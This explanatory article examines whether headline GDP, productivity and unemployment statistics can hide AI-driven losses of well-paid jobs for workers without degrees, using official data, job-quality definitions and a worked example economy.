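# Do GDP, productivity and unemployment figures hide the loss of good jobs to AI?

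## The claim that AI is good for the economy, and the figures behind it

Economists, governments and newspapers judge an economy mostly by gross domestic product (GDP), productivity and the unemployment rate. GDP measures output, productivity measures output relative to the labour and equipment used to produce it, and the unemployment rate tracks people who want work but don't have it. Companies that build artificial intelligence, and governments that want more of it, cite these figures to argue that AI is making people better off, or at least not harming them. The first step in testing such a claim is to find out what it is based on, which is sometimes an official statistic, often a forecast, and occasionally no measurement at all.

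The test matters because AI may remove good jobs, and the people who held them may settle for worse ones. A good job here is one that pays well for the worker's qualifications and offers security, tolerable conditions and some chance of promotion. Workers without a four-year degree are most at risk because fewer well-paid occupations are open to them. If good jobs were lost in this way, output could keep rising and almost everyone could still have a job.

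### What the figures measure

GDP is the value of everything a country produces for final use in a given period. Statisticians usually add it up from spending:

GDP = consumer spending + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Imports are subtracted because the other items include goods made abroad. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, a Commerce Department agency, publishes the US figure every quarter in releases such as *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). "Real" GDP removes the effect of price changes, and the agency quotes quarterly growth as an annual rate, which is how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. An annual rate of 4.3% means that the economy grew by about 1.1% in three months. The agency also publishes gross domestic income, which adds up the wages, profits and other incomes earned from producing the same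 output. In principle the two totals are equal, and a dollar of profit adds as much to them as a dollar of wages.

Labour productivity is output per hour:

labour productivity = real output ÷ hours worked

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures labor productivity as output per hour worked. The hours in its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) include those of self-employed and unpaid family workers. Productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours, so productivity rises when a firm sells more with the same staff or the same amount with fewer staff.

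Total factor productivity takes account of equipment as well as hours. It is the part of output growth left over once the growth of both has had its due:

total factor productivity growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × growth in hours

Here α is capital's share of national income, roughly 0.4 in the US. If output grows by 4%, capital by 6% and hours by 1%, labour productivity rises by 3%, but total factor productivity rises by 4 − 2.4 − 0.6 = 1%. The other 2 points of labour productivity growth came from buying more machines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles this figure too, once a year. Because total factor productivity is calculated as a remainder, any error in measuring capital affects it.

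The unemployment rate is a fraction of the labour force, not of the population:

unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed) × 100

People count as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and, with a few exceptions, have looked for work in the past four weeks. Someone who gives up looking is no longer counted among the unemployed or in the labor force, the two figures used to calculate the unemployment rate. The rate comes from a monthly survey of households, while the count of payroll jobs that newspapers print beside it comes from a separate survey of employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes both in *The Employment Situation* (2026). The UK's Office for National Statistics compiles the equivalents of all these figures.

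### Claims that rest on them

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the plainest case for judging AI by GDP. In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Satya Nadella*), he dismissed companies' announcements that they had reached artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work) and said, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%." He expected the main winners to be the industries that use AI, and technology firms to do well as a result. Growth of 10% a year would double world output in a little over seven years, and no single company could fake it. But the growth figure would be the same whoever received the extra output. Nadella also described rich countries as growing at 2%, or at zero after inflation. The 2% usually quoted is already net of inflation, so it helps to establish early whether a speaker's growth figures are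 adjusted for it.

Three months later, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a possible future in which "the economy grows at 10% a year" and "20% of people don't have jobs". That future would be a success by Nadella's benchmark of 10% growth. Amodei warned of unemployment between 10% and 20% within one to five years, which any government would notice. The damage would be harder to detect if displaced people found other work at lower pay.

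Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, relied on the unemployment rate to argue in July 2026 that AI had so far had no significant effect on the US labour market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*, reported the evidence: an unemployment rate of 4.2% in June, about as many vacancies as unemployed people, and no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. McCrory acknowledged that hiring of young workers in such jobs had softened. The evidence is a serious argument against the claim that AI is already putting people out of work on a large scale, but it is much less relevant to what the work pays. Amodei had warned in January 2026 of a lasting underclass of unemployed and very low-paid people, and the low-paid would not show up in McCrory's comparison.

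British ministers have relied on forecasts. In January 2025 they launched the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which aims to raise productivity by spreading AI through the public and private sectors. The press release cited an estimate by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that AI, if fully embraced, could add as much as 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity, worth up to £47 billion a year on average over a decade. It introduced the estimate with the prospect of "more money in the pockets of working people". Dorrell's *The IMF says the UK is primed to benefit from AI* gives the IMF's range for the UK as 0.9 to 1.5 points, so ministers quoted the top of it. The estimate also covers only output, so it does not show that working people would have more money.

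The newer official estimate is lower. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans* cites a 2025 estimate by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that adopting AI could raise productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. It translates that into £55 billion to £140 billion of gross value added (GDP before taxes and subsidies on products) by 2030. The bottom of this range is less than a third of the figure in the 2025 press release. Both estimates depend on how widely firms adopt AI, and because they are forecasts, they don't show that anyone has benefited yet.

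Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, reports that on 10 June 2026 Donald Trump told journalists about coming talks with AI executives on "giving back" to the public, and said that if this happened "the public will become very rich". This was a conditional promise of a transfer with no statistic behind it, and it cannot be checked until somebody names an amount and the recipients.

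OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had set out its economic goals two days earlier in *Built for broad benefit*. Altman and Pachocki (2026) pledge to "accelerate the economy" by speeding up science, productivity and growth, while working to ensure that the gains are "widely shared". Statistical agencies measure productivity and growth every quarter, but Altman and Pachocki give no figure for how widely the gains should be shared. Their historical model is electrification, whose benefits they illustrate with averages, including a rise of about 50% in average income after inflation. Average income can rise while a large minority becomes worse off. In its policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) had listed "universal prosperity" among its principles and supported portable benefits, public wealth funds and "workforce transparency measures" that would help outsiders see how AI is changing jobs. The transparency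 measures would be more useful than the principle to anyone testing OpenAI's claims.

### Anthropic's trigger

Only Anthropic named a statistic that should decide when governments act. Its *Economic Policy Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 10 June 2026, arranges proposals to the US government by how badly AI disrupts employment. The framework uses the unemployment rate as its "primary trigger" because the rate is "widely understood, regularly measured, and directly captures labor market health". Anthropic's own summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds that if growth and unemployment accelerate together, high unemployment is the "single strongest signal" that a large part of society is missing out on the new wealth. That is surely right for the world Amodei sketched in 2025.

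The framework has three tiers. The lowest assumes unemployment of about 5% "with churn". For this tier, Anthropic proposes measures it thinks are sensible in any case: investment accounts for every American, training grants, tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles, and wage insurance (a capped, temporary top-up for people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one). At about 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance, add support for the hardest-hit industries, and back rules and incentives that slow firms in replacing workers. The top tier begins when unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. Anthropic gives no figure for this threshold, but the US rate came close to 15% in April 2020 and 25% in 1933. Anthropic is not yet ready to recommend specific policies for this tier, though it lists candidates such as a basic income and taxes on AI use.

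The trigger has a practical advantage that Anthropic does not spell out. The unemployment rate is published within days of the end of the month and is seldom revised much, whereas the other headline figures can change considerably. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4% and a month later at 4.3%. Labour productivity growth for the same quarter was revised from 3.6%, the figure in the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), to 4.9% in December. A benefit that switched on and off with numbers like these would be hard to run. The United States already uses unemployment as a trigger in its Extended Benefits programme, which since 1970 has lengthened unemployment insurance in states where joblessness is high. Anthropic notes that the programme's triggers can fire late and unevenly.

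Anthropic concedes this weakness. It says people may stay in work while their pay, security and job quality decline, so it asks governments to watch four more signals: labour force participation (the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one), underemployment, wages, and the labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers). But it sets no threshold for any of them and ties no tier to them. If AI pushed several million people into worse-paid jobs and unemployment stayed at 4%, the wage insurance in the lowest tier might help some of them for a while, but the trigger would not move. Anthropic comes close to admitting this in its description of that tier, where it writes that at 5% "the headline numbers look normal" while skills that took years to acquire lose their value. It also asks for better official statistics, and for AI companies, itself included,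 to report on how customers use their systems and what happens to the workforce. Without such data, it would be hard to connect changes in the four signals to AI.

### The readings in late 2026

The US economy ended 2026 in good health by the headline figures. Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. When the first estimate came out, Brown (2026) credited AI investment and consumer spending in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*. Labour productivity rose at a rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, because output grew by 4.9% while hours did not grow. Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes one economist who called the jobs report "awesomely strong".

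The signals on Anthropic's second list look worse.

| Figure | Latest US reading | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | up 4.3% (annual rate), third quarter | Bureau of Economic Analysis |
| Labour productivity | up 4.9% (annual rate), third quarter; up 2.4% on a year earlier | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Unemployment rate | 4.0%, November | Rainey |
| Hourly wages | up 3% over the year to November, with prices up about 3.7% | Rainey |
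| Labour share | 52.7%, third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

Participation also slipped, to 61.8% in November. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Welcome to the new zero’*, reports that the labour force shrank by 178,000 that month while only 22,000 more people were in work, which is how unemployment could fall even though employers cut 6,000 jobs. In *Job Market Shows Signs of Strength as Hiring Picks Up* (Rainey, 2026), the economist Heather Long reasonably called the October report "strong on every level", but also observed that inflation had wiped out practically all wage gains since January 2025.

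Pay looks better on a broader measure. Real hourly compensation, which includes benefits, rose by 0.7% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, though productivity rose by 2.4%. Nothing in the table identifies AI as the cause of the weaker numbers. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, whose work Lichtenberg cites, attribute the fall in the number of new jobs the country needs each month to lower immigration. The 4.9% productivity figure is one quarter's growth at an annual rate, which is volatile. Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, close to its average since 1947, and a company that quotes 4.9% as the effect of AI has picked the most flattering number available.

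### What it would mean for a loss to be hidden

A hypothetical case shows how the loss of a good job can go unseen in all the headline figures. An insurer pays a claims clerk without a degree $62,000 a year. Software takes over the clerk's work, and after three weeks of searching the clerk takes a warehouse job at $40,000. The insurer settles as many claims as before with fewer hours of work, so its productivity rises. The warehouse ships a little more, so GDP rises slightly. The clerk may be counted as unemployed in one household survey, but is counted as employed after that. The salary that the insurer no longer pays counts as profit in gross domestic income, or goes to policyholders as lower premiums.

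The statisticians' figures are correct, but they leave out the $22,000 a year that the clerk has lost, because their designers set out to measure other things. A loss can therefore be hidden without anyone having doctored the numbers. Good numbers are not evidence of a hidden loss, either. We would expect unemployment of 4.0% whether AI were harming nobody or moving a great many clerks into warehouses. Telling these cases apart requires a statistic that would differ between them, and that requires a working definition of the kind of job the clerk had.

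## Deciding what counts as a good job

To count the good jobs lost to AI, an analyst must first decide which jobs are good, and that choice can change the answer. The insurance clerk in the earlier example earned $62,000 a year, more than the typical American employee, so an analyst who draws the line at typical pay would count the clerk's job as a good job lost. The pay line in Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2025), a national survey, is $63,450 for a full-time worker, and an analyst who used that line alone would not count it.

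### Pay thresholds

Analysts usually count a job as good if it pays more than the median wage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts the US median at $24.51 an hour in May 2025, or about $50,980 for a full-time year of 2,080 hours. Half of all jobs always pay more than the median, so the overall share of good jobs cannot change under this definition. The median is useful for examining which good jobs are open to a particular group.

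*Opportunity Occupations Revisited*, a 2019 Philadelphia Fed paper by researchers at two regional branches of the US central bank, counts jobs that are open to people without a bachelor's degree and typically pay more than the national median, adjusted for local prices. Such jobs made up 21.6% of employment in the large metropolitan areas studied, ranging from 14.6% to 34.0% across areas. The economist Nicole Summers-Gabr instead used the local median to pick out six occupations in St. Louis, according to St. Louis Magazine's *‘Opportunity occupations’ provide good salaries, no degree needed, Fed says*. The local median is useful for advising job seekers in one place, but it is lower in poorly paid regions, so a poor region can still have plenty of "good" jobs.

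The definition of a good job can also depend on the worker's age. Georgetown University Center on Education and the Workforce's *The Future of Good Jobs* requires pay of at least $43,000 for workers aged 25 to 44 and $55,000 for those aged 45 to 64, in 2020 dollars and adjusted for each state's cost of living. A job paying $50,000 is good for a 40-year-old but not for a 50-year-old. Using this definition, the 2024 report projects that the United States will have 87.8 million good jobs in 2031, of which 13.2 million will go to people with a high school education and 16.4 million to people with some training beyond it but no bachelor's degree. Strohl, the centre's director, concludes that faith in well-paid work for people with only a high school diploma is "largely misplaced". Because the projections date from 2024, they cannot show what AI has done since.

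### Worker rent

Worker rent is the part of a wage above what the same person could earn in their next best job:

worker rent = current pay − pay in the next best job

If the warehouse was the clerk's best alternative, the clerk's rent was $62,000 − $40,000 = $22,000 a year. A software developer on $136,000, roughly the median for that occupation, who could move to a rival firm for $134,000 has a rent of only $2,000. A pay threshold would rank the developer's job higher because it pays more than twice as much, even though the clerk has far more to lose. This difference matters here because there is evidence that firms tend to automate high-rent work.

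No statistical agency can observe someone's next best job, so researchers estimate it by comparing similar workers in different firms or by following people who lose their jobs. Comparisons between firms can mislead. In a rating of 1,750 large employers reported by Work Shift, retail sales roles paid 91% more on average at the top-rated companies than at companies that earned no award. Part of that gap is probably economic rent, but some could reflect more expensive cities or higher commission on costlier goods.

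Rent can also rise because a worker's alternatives get worse. Suppose AI removes most claims jobs, so that a clerk who still has one could now earn only $35,000 elsewhere. That clerk's rent has gone up by $5,000 without a pay rise. An analyst should therefore use rent to measure what a displaced worker loses, and count jobs some other way.

### Indices of job quality

A well-paid job may still be dangerous or insecure, or offer no prospect of promotion. Gallup and its partners, including the nonprofit Jobs for the Future and the W.E. Upjohn Institute, a labour research centre, therefore scored jobs on five dimensions. In January and February 2025 they surveyed 18,429 adults who had worked for pay in the previous week.

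| Dimension | What a job needs |
|---|---|
| Financial well-being | For full-time workers, pay of at least $5,287.50 a month, some paid time off, and confidence that the job will last |
| Workplace culture and safety | Safety, respect and support, with no discrimination, harassment or bullying |
| Growth and development | Opportunities for promotion, recent training, and the chance to learn new things |
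| Agency and voice | About as much influence over pay, conditions and new technology as workers think they should have |
| Work structure and autonomy | Predictable hours, freedom in how to do the work, and enough time to do it |

The pay threshold is three times the federal poverty level for a family of two. Part-time workers can meet the financial standard on lower pay if, for example, they aren't in financial distress and don't want more hours. Each dimension is scored 1 (high), 2 (medium) or 3 (low), and a job counts as a quality job if its average score is below 1.67. A job rated low on the financial dimension doesn't count, whatever its average.

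Gallup describes a quality job as one that meets the standard on at least three of five dimensions, but it classifies jobs by their average score, counting high as 1, medium as 2 and low as 3. A job with three high scores and two low ones averages 1.8 and fails, while a job with two high scores and three medium ones averages 1.6 and passes. Better scheduling alone can therefore turn a job into a quality job with no change in pay. Anyone who cites a rising share of quality jobs as a benefit of AI should also publish the five separate scores.

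In 2025, 40% of workers had quality jobs. Among employees, a group that leaves out contractors and the self-employed, the share was 39%. It was 28% for those with a high school education or less, 35% for those with a two-year associate degree, and 47% for those with a bachelor's degree. Men (45%) were more likely than women (34%) to have a quality job. The share was 48% in financial activities, which includes insurance, and 26% in warehousing, so the clerk moved from one of the better industries to one of the worst.

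In the second survey, in early 2026, the share was 41%. Peck (2026), in *A majority of Americans have low-quality jobs*, calls this unchanged, and the one-point difference is within the margin of error. A steady share could still hide many people losing quality jobs while others gained them. Researchers can check for this by tracking the more than 11,000 people who, according to Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026), answered both surveys.

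Jobs for the Future's *American Job Quality Study* (2026) reports that 52% of employees who use AI at least weekly have quality jobs, compared with 32% of those who never use it. But as Peck points out, AI use is more common in the better jobs that graduates typically hold, so the gap could exist even if AI had improved nobody's job.

The OECD's *Job quality* sets out a framework with three parts: earnings quality, labour market security and the working environment. Earnings quality combines the level of pay with how equally workers share it, so if two countries have the same average pay, the one with more unequal pay scores lower. The working environment covers non-economic aspects of a job, such as whether workers face heavy demands with little control or support.

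Labour market security depends on the risk of unemployment, how long it lasts and how much of the lost pay unemployment insurance replaces. If workers have a 5% chance of losing their job in a year, stay unemployed for six months on average and receive 40% of their old pay during that time, their expected loss is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 1.5% of a year's pay. The calculation covers the clerk's three weeks without work but not the lower salary afterwards. The framework is also better suited to comparing countries or large groups than to counting good jobs, because a single job has no distribution of earnings.

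### Well-paid jobs open without a degree

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates employment and pay in about 830 occupations. The table lists six that people commonly enter without a four-year degree and that have median pay above the national median. The annual pay figures assume full-time, year-round work.

| Occupation | Jobs, May 2025 | Median annual pay | Usual entry requirement | Median above Gallup's $63,450? |
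|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | 324,230 | $78,000 | High school diploma | Yes |
| Engineering technicians | 390,860 | $73,470 | Two-year degree | Yes |
| Property managers | 311,180 | $69,990 | High school diploma | Yes |
| Food service managers | 238,430 | $69,390 | High school diploma | Yes |
| Electricians | 757,220 | $63,190 | High school diploma and apprenticeship | No |
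| Computer user support specialists | 717,190 | $61,860 | Some college | No |

The skilled trades are the best-known route. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians* reports 821,000 electricians and projects 9% growth in the decade to 2035. Its total is higher than the table's because it includes the self-employed. Elevator installers and repairers earn $109,820 on average. In infrastructure work more broadly, the Philadelphia Fed found that 78% to 87% of jobs open to people without a degree in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware were in occupations paying above the national median.

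Experienced tradespeople can move up to supervise others. Construction had 812,210 first-line supervisors in May 2025, earning an average of $86,450 a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2025) counted 685,140 first-line production supervisors in May 2024.

Office and sales work is more mixed. Claims adjusters and executive assistants earn well above the median, but customer service representatives average only $46,590. In sales, people who sell to other businesses can earn good money without a degree, but most of the 3.9 million retail salespeople earn much less. Some mid-level clerical jobs fall below most pay thresholds but matter because they lead to better ones.

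Men and women tend to hold different jobs on this list. Fewer than one electrician in twenty is a woman, while women hold roughly nine in ten secretarial and administrative assistant jobs. If AI removed 100,000 well-paid administrative jobs while data centre construction created 100,000 for electricians, the total would not change, but most of the people losing jobs would be women and nearly all of those hired would be men. The pay figures above do not show such a shift because they come from an employer survey that does not split workers by sex. An analyst has to combine them with household surveys, which do.

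### One workforce, two counts

The six occupations in the table contain 2.74 million jobs. All six count as good occupations if the threshold is the national median of $50,980. Only four meet Gallup's pay line, which cuts the number of good jobs by more than half, to 1.26 million. Electricians account for much of the difference, and their median pay is only $260 below Gallup's line. The official pay figures exclude overtime, which is common among electricians, so many of them would be above the line in practice.

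Counting other qualities besides pay also changes the total for the whole workforce. In the 2025 survey, about half of employees earned more than Gallup's pay line, but only 39% had quality jobs. Applied to the 155.5 million jobs in the official survey, those shares give about 78 million good jobs by pay alone and 61 million by the full index. The 17 million difference is larger than any plausible estimate of the jobs AI has removed so far. A company could therefore report a gain in good jobs by changing its definition from one year to the next. It is safest to choose a definition before looking at the data, keep it, and also report the result under a second one.

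### Errors that creep in over time

A threshold fixed in dollars gets easier to pass every year. The Philadelphia Fed's 2019 study used a national median of $37,690, about $13,000 below the 2025 median. By that line, the average customer service job, at $46,590, would still count as a good one. *Good Jobs that Pay without a BA* (Carnevale, Strohl and colleagues, 2017) used $35,000 for younger workers and $45,000 for those over 45, and Georgetown's researchers have since raised these lines. Tying the line to prices solves this problem, but tying it to the median creates a different one, because if AI pushed down pay across the economy, the median would fall too and just as many jobs would pass.

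A job can also get worse while its title stays the same. Electricians' median pay rose 1.3%, from $62,350 in May 2024 to $63,190 a year later, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded a 2.4% rise in consumer prices over roughly the same period. The typical electrician's pay therefore bought slightly less. FRED's *Employed full time* lists electricians' weekly pay for every year since 2000, but the figures are not adjusted for inflation.

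An analyst who classes whole occupations by their median pay can miss much larger falls. Suppose insurers let AI assess claims and pay new adjusters $45,000 to check the results. The occupation's median would stay above the $50,980 line as long as more than half of adjusters earned more than that, so as many as 160,000 of the 324,230 jobs could fall below the line while the analyst still counted all of them as good.

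Averages that mix long-serving staff with new hires can also hide a cut in starting pay. If an office has 100 employees on $70,000 and replaces ten who retire with ten people on $45,000, average pay falls by less than 4%, to $67,500, and the median doesn't change, although nobody can now get a job there at the old salary. If the firm then stops hiring juniors and lets those ten go, average pay rises back to $70,000, which looks like an improvement. The official occupational figures are slow to show such changes because they pool three years of surveys, and the May 2025 edition uses responses from as far back as November 2022. Comparing this year's starting pay with last year's would show the cut immediately.

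## Reading GDP and productivity

A cut in starting pay does not show up in GDP or productivity, because neither figure measures who earns what. A small invented economy illustrates how poorly both figures can reflect what happens to workers.

### The example economy

The example economy has 1,000 workers, of whom 960 have jobs and 40 are unemployed at the start. A hundred hold good jobs at $70,000 a year, the other 860 earn $40,000, and GDP is $60 million. To keep the arithmetic simple, prices never change, everyone works the same hours, and the firms' owners receive all non-wage income as profit.

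AI then takes over the work of 80 people in good jobs. Of those people, 68 find jobs that pay $40,000 and 12 leave the labour force. In this example, GDP rises by 3%, because firms still get the old work done and the 68 produce something in their new jobs.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good jobs at $70,000 | 100 | 20 | −80 |
| Jobs at $40,000 | 860 | 928 | +68 |
| GDP | $60.00m | $61.80m | +3.0% |
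| Output per worker | $62,500 | $65,190 | +4.3% |
| Wage bill | $41.40m | $38.52m | −$2.88m |
| Profits | $18.60m | $23.28m | +$4.68m |
| Labour share | 69.0% | 62.3% | −6.7 points |

The 68 people who changed jobs lose $30,000 a year each, and the 12 who left lose $70,000 each, for a total of $2.88 million. Profits rise by that amount plus the $1.8 million of extra output, so more than 60% of the owners' gain is money that used to be wages. This transfer does not change GDP, because it adds to profits exactly what it takes from wages.

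The 3% growth is an assumption, and it holds only if the owners spend or invest their gains at home. If they bought imports or left the money idle while workers cut back, GDP would grow less and might even shrink, so a large enough loss of wages could show up in GDP.

Output per worker rises by more than GDP because 12 fewer people are working. Even if GDP had stayed at $60 million, output per worker would have risen by 1.3%. If AI had instead helped the 100 well-paid workers do more, with no jobs lost and the same 3% growth in GDP, output per worker would have risen by only 3%. The economy that lost 80 good jobs therefore has the better productivity figure.

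If the 100 good jobs made up an entire industry, and it produced the same output with 20 people, its output per worker would be five times as high. National output per worker changes much less, partly because displaced workers often move into less productive work, which lowers the average.

The labour share does react, though it moves more slowly in the real economy than in the example. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% for the fourth quarter of 2025, and the latest reading, three quarters later, is only about a point lower.

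### Office industries that grow without hiring

Something similar to the example has been happening in American offices. Finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services produce more than 40% of US GDP with about 20% of the workforce. For decades they hired as they grew, except in recessions. Levanon, in *A Productivity Regime Shift in the White-Collar Core*, combined official output and employment figures by industry and found that since 2022 the group's output has kept rising while its employment has flattened and then slipped. The rest of the private sector shows no comparable change.

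Employment in these industries peaked in April 2023 and has since fallen by 2%, while jobs in all other sectors have grown by 3.7%, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). The 2% fall understates the change, because these industries used to add 569,000 jobs a year. They would employ 2.3 million more people if hiring had continued at its 2010s pace, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy*.

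The jobs lost were not necessarily good ones. Professional and business services include temp agencies, cleaners and security guards as well as lawyers, so a fall in the total doesn't show which jobs went. Levanon's measure is output per employee, not per hour, and the two agencies that supply the data draw industry boundaries slightly differently. An industry's contribution to GDP consists mostly of the pay and profits it generates. When that contribution rises and headcount falls, pay or profit per remaining worker must have gone up (setting price changes aside), but output per employee cannot show which. Levanon does not attribute the change to AI, since the data can't isolate its role, and the decline began when the tools were much weaker. Firms had also hired too many people in 2021 and 2022.

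Morgan Stanley's economists sorted industries by exposure, the share of their work that AI can do. *The uncomfortable truth about AI and the American worker* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the most exposed quarter contributed 1.7 of the 2.4 percentage points of US productivity growth in the year to the end of 2025, up from 0.7 points a year earlier. Employment trends were broadly similar in high-, medium- and low-exposure industries. On its podcast, *Thoughts on the Market*, the bank attributes the gains mainly to faster output growth rather than shorter hours.

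This is the best evidence in the productivity data for the optimistic reading, but it seems to conflict with Levanon's findings. The two analyses group industries differently, and Levanon looks back three years, while Morgan Stanley compares one year with the next. Part of the difference may be that the job cuts came before the gains in output. But even if headcount held steady, Morgan Stanley's calculation would not show whether insurers had replaced their adjusters with lower-paid checkers.

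Productivity gains in exposed industries also need not come from AI. Across 59 industries, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that the exposed ones became more capital intensive between 2021 and 2024, and workers with more equipment produce more whether or not it runs AI. Total factor productivity excludes the effect of extra equipment, and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version that also excludes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder, as when a warehouse adds a night shift. That version grew by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

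Ernie Tedeschi's analysis, described in Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026), also attributes the boom to better use of existing capital. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), judge that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far. These analyses weaken the case of both companies that credit AI with all of the recent productivity growth and critics who cite that growth as evidence that AI has already replaced workers on a large scale.

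### What data centres add to growth

AI can raise GDP before anybody uses it, because spending on building it counts as investment. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports an estimate by the Harvard economist Jason Furman. He calculated that without spending on data centres and information processing technology, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025. People have since repeated the figure as if AI were holding up the whole economy.

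The calculation excluded the technology spending but still subtracted the imports bought with it. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $1 billion, including $750 million of imported contents. Investment rises by $1 billion and imports rise by $750 million. Because GDP subtracts imports, the direct gain is $250 million. Without the data centre, the company would not have bought those imports either.

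Thirteen months later, Furman (2026) produced a better estimate in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* by running the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy with and without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that 75% of this was imported, including about 90% of the spending on computers but only 10% of the spending on construction. The buildout alone had raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points. Adding the rise in AI share prices, which makes shareholders feel richer and spend more, brings the totals to about 0.6% and 0.3 points.

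The 0.3% is a gain in the level of GDP since mid-2024, or a little over a tenth of a percentage point of growth a year. It can't explain much of the growth in a quarter when GDP rose at an annual rate of 4.3%. In Furman's simulation, the gain reaches 0.45% by the end of 2028 if data-centre spending settles at 1.6% of GDP, the level it is on course to reach by the end of 2026.

Economists could use other models, and Furman warns in *What If?* that this one tends to show small responses to any change, partly because its estimates come from calmer times. On the other hand, the true import share may be above 75%, which would make the effect even smaller. The simulation also leaves out any effect of AI on productivity once the data centres are running.

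For workers without a degree, data-centre construction may matter more than the GDP figure, since it employs electricians and other trades. But not all of these jobs are extra. In Furman's simulation, the extra demand pushes up interest rates, which holds back housing and other building. Over the past year, spending on nonresidential construction other than data centres and power has fallen by 13% after adjusting for costs, and spending on factories by 22%. If a government counts electricians' jobs on data-centre sites as good jobs created by AI, it should also count any electricians' jobs lost on factory sites because of the boom.

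### Benefits that GDP misses

GDP can also understate how much AI helps people. Cheaper services are the easier case, because real GDP is supposed to account for them. If competition forced the owners in the example economy to pass on the $2.88 million saved in wages as lower prices, prices would fall by nearly 5%, and pay of $40,000 would buy about $1,950 more than before. Real GDP would still rise by 3%, as it did when the owners kept the money, so it wouldn't show this widespread gain, just as it didn't show the workers' loss. The 68 people who moved to lower-paid jobs would still be about $28,000 a year worse off.

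Real GDP accounts for falling prices only if statisticians can measure them, and AI prices are unusually hard to measure. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) found that the lowest price of AI output at a fixed level of ability drops by about 97% a year. Newer models write longer answers, which offsets some of the saving, so a dollar buys roughly 16 times as much as it did a year earlier. Spending on computing for AI rose by about 142% in 2025, to 2.42 times its previous level, so customers received nearly 39 times as much AI output (2.42 × 16). Official price indices for software change far more slowly. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, a policy brief for the Peterson Institute, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) put the AI sector at only about $250 billion in 2025 before adjusting for quality, and call for separate official accounts to track it.

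Most of this output never enters GDP directly, because firms use it to make other things. When an insurer buys AI to process claims, GDP counts the insurance and not the AI, so an improvement in the AI affects GDP only if the insurer sells more cover or charges less for it. If all the measured improvement had passed fully into final goods, US growth in 2025 would have been 4 percentage points higher than reported. Korinek and McKelvey present this as an upper bound and do not claim that AI makes today's headline GDP materially wrong. Their figures depend on benchmark scores, and Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) objects that a tool 20 times as powerful is seldom worth 20 times as much to its user. Korinek, who wrote the paper in a separate academic role, also works at the Anthropic Institute, which is relevant when AI companies cite the research.

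Free services are a bigger gap. GDP values things at their price, so a chatbot that costs the user nothing adds nothing through its price, however useful it is. To put a value on such tools, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a payment. Each person saw one amount, picked at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each amount traces out a demand curve, and the area under it gives the average value of a month's access, $124.50. The total follows from multiplying this by 115 million users and 12 months:

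$124.50 × 115 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion a year

Consumer surplus is the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. For generative AI, it was $116 billion in July 2025, and Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts it at $183 billion for July 2026, roughly half a percent of US GDP. AI companies' worldwide revenue from consumers was only about $14 billion in 2025, so most of the benefit goes to users.

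The median user would give up access to the tools for about $11 a month, or $137 a year, far below the average of nearly $1,500. Frequent users value the tools most. College education made no significant difference to how much users valued them once other characteristics were held constant, so there is no sign that users without a degree benefit less.

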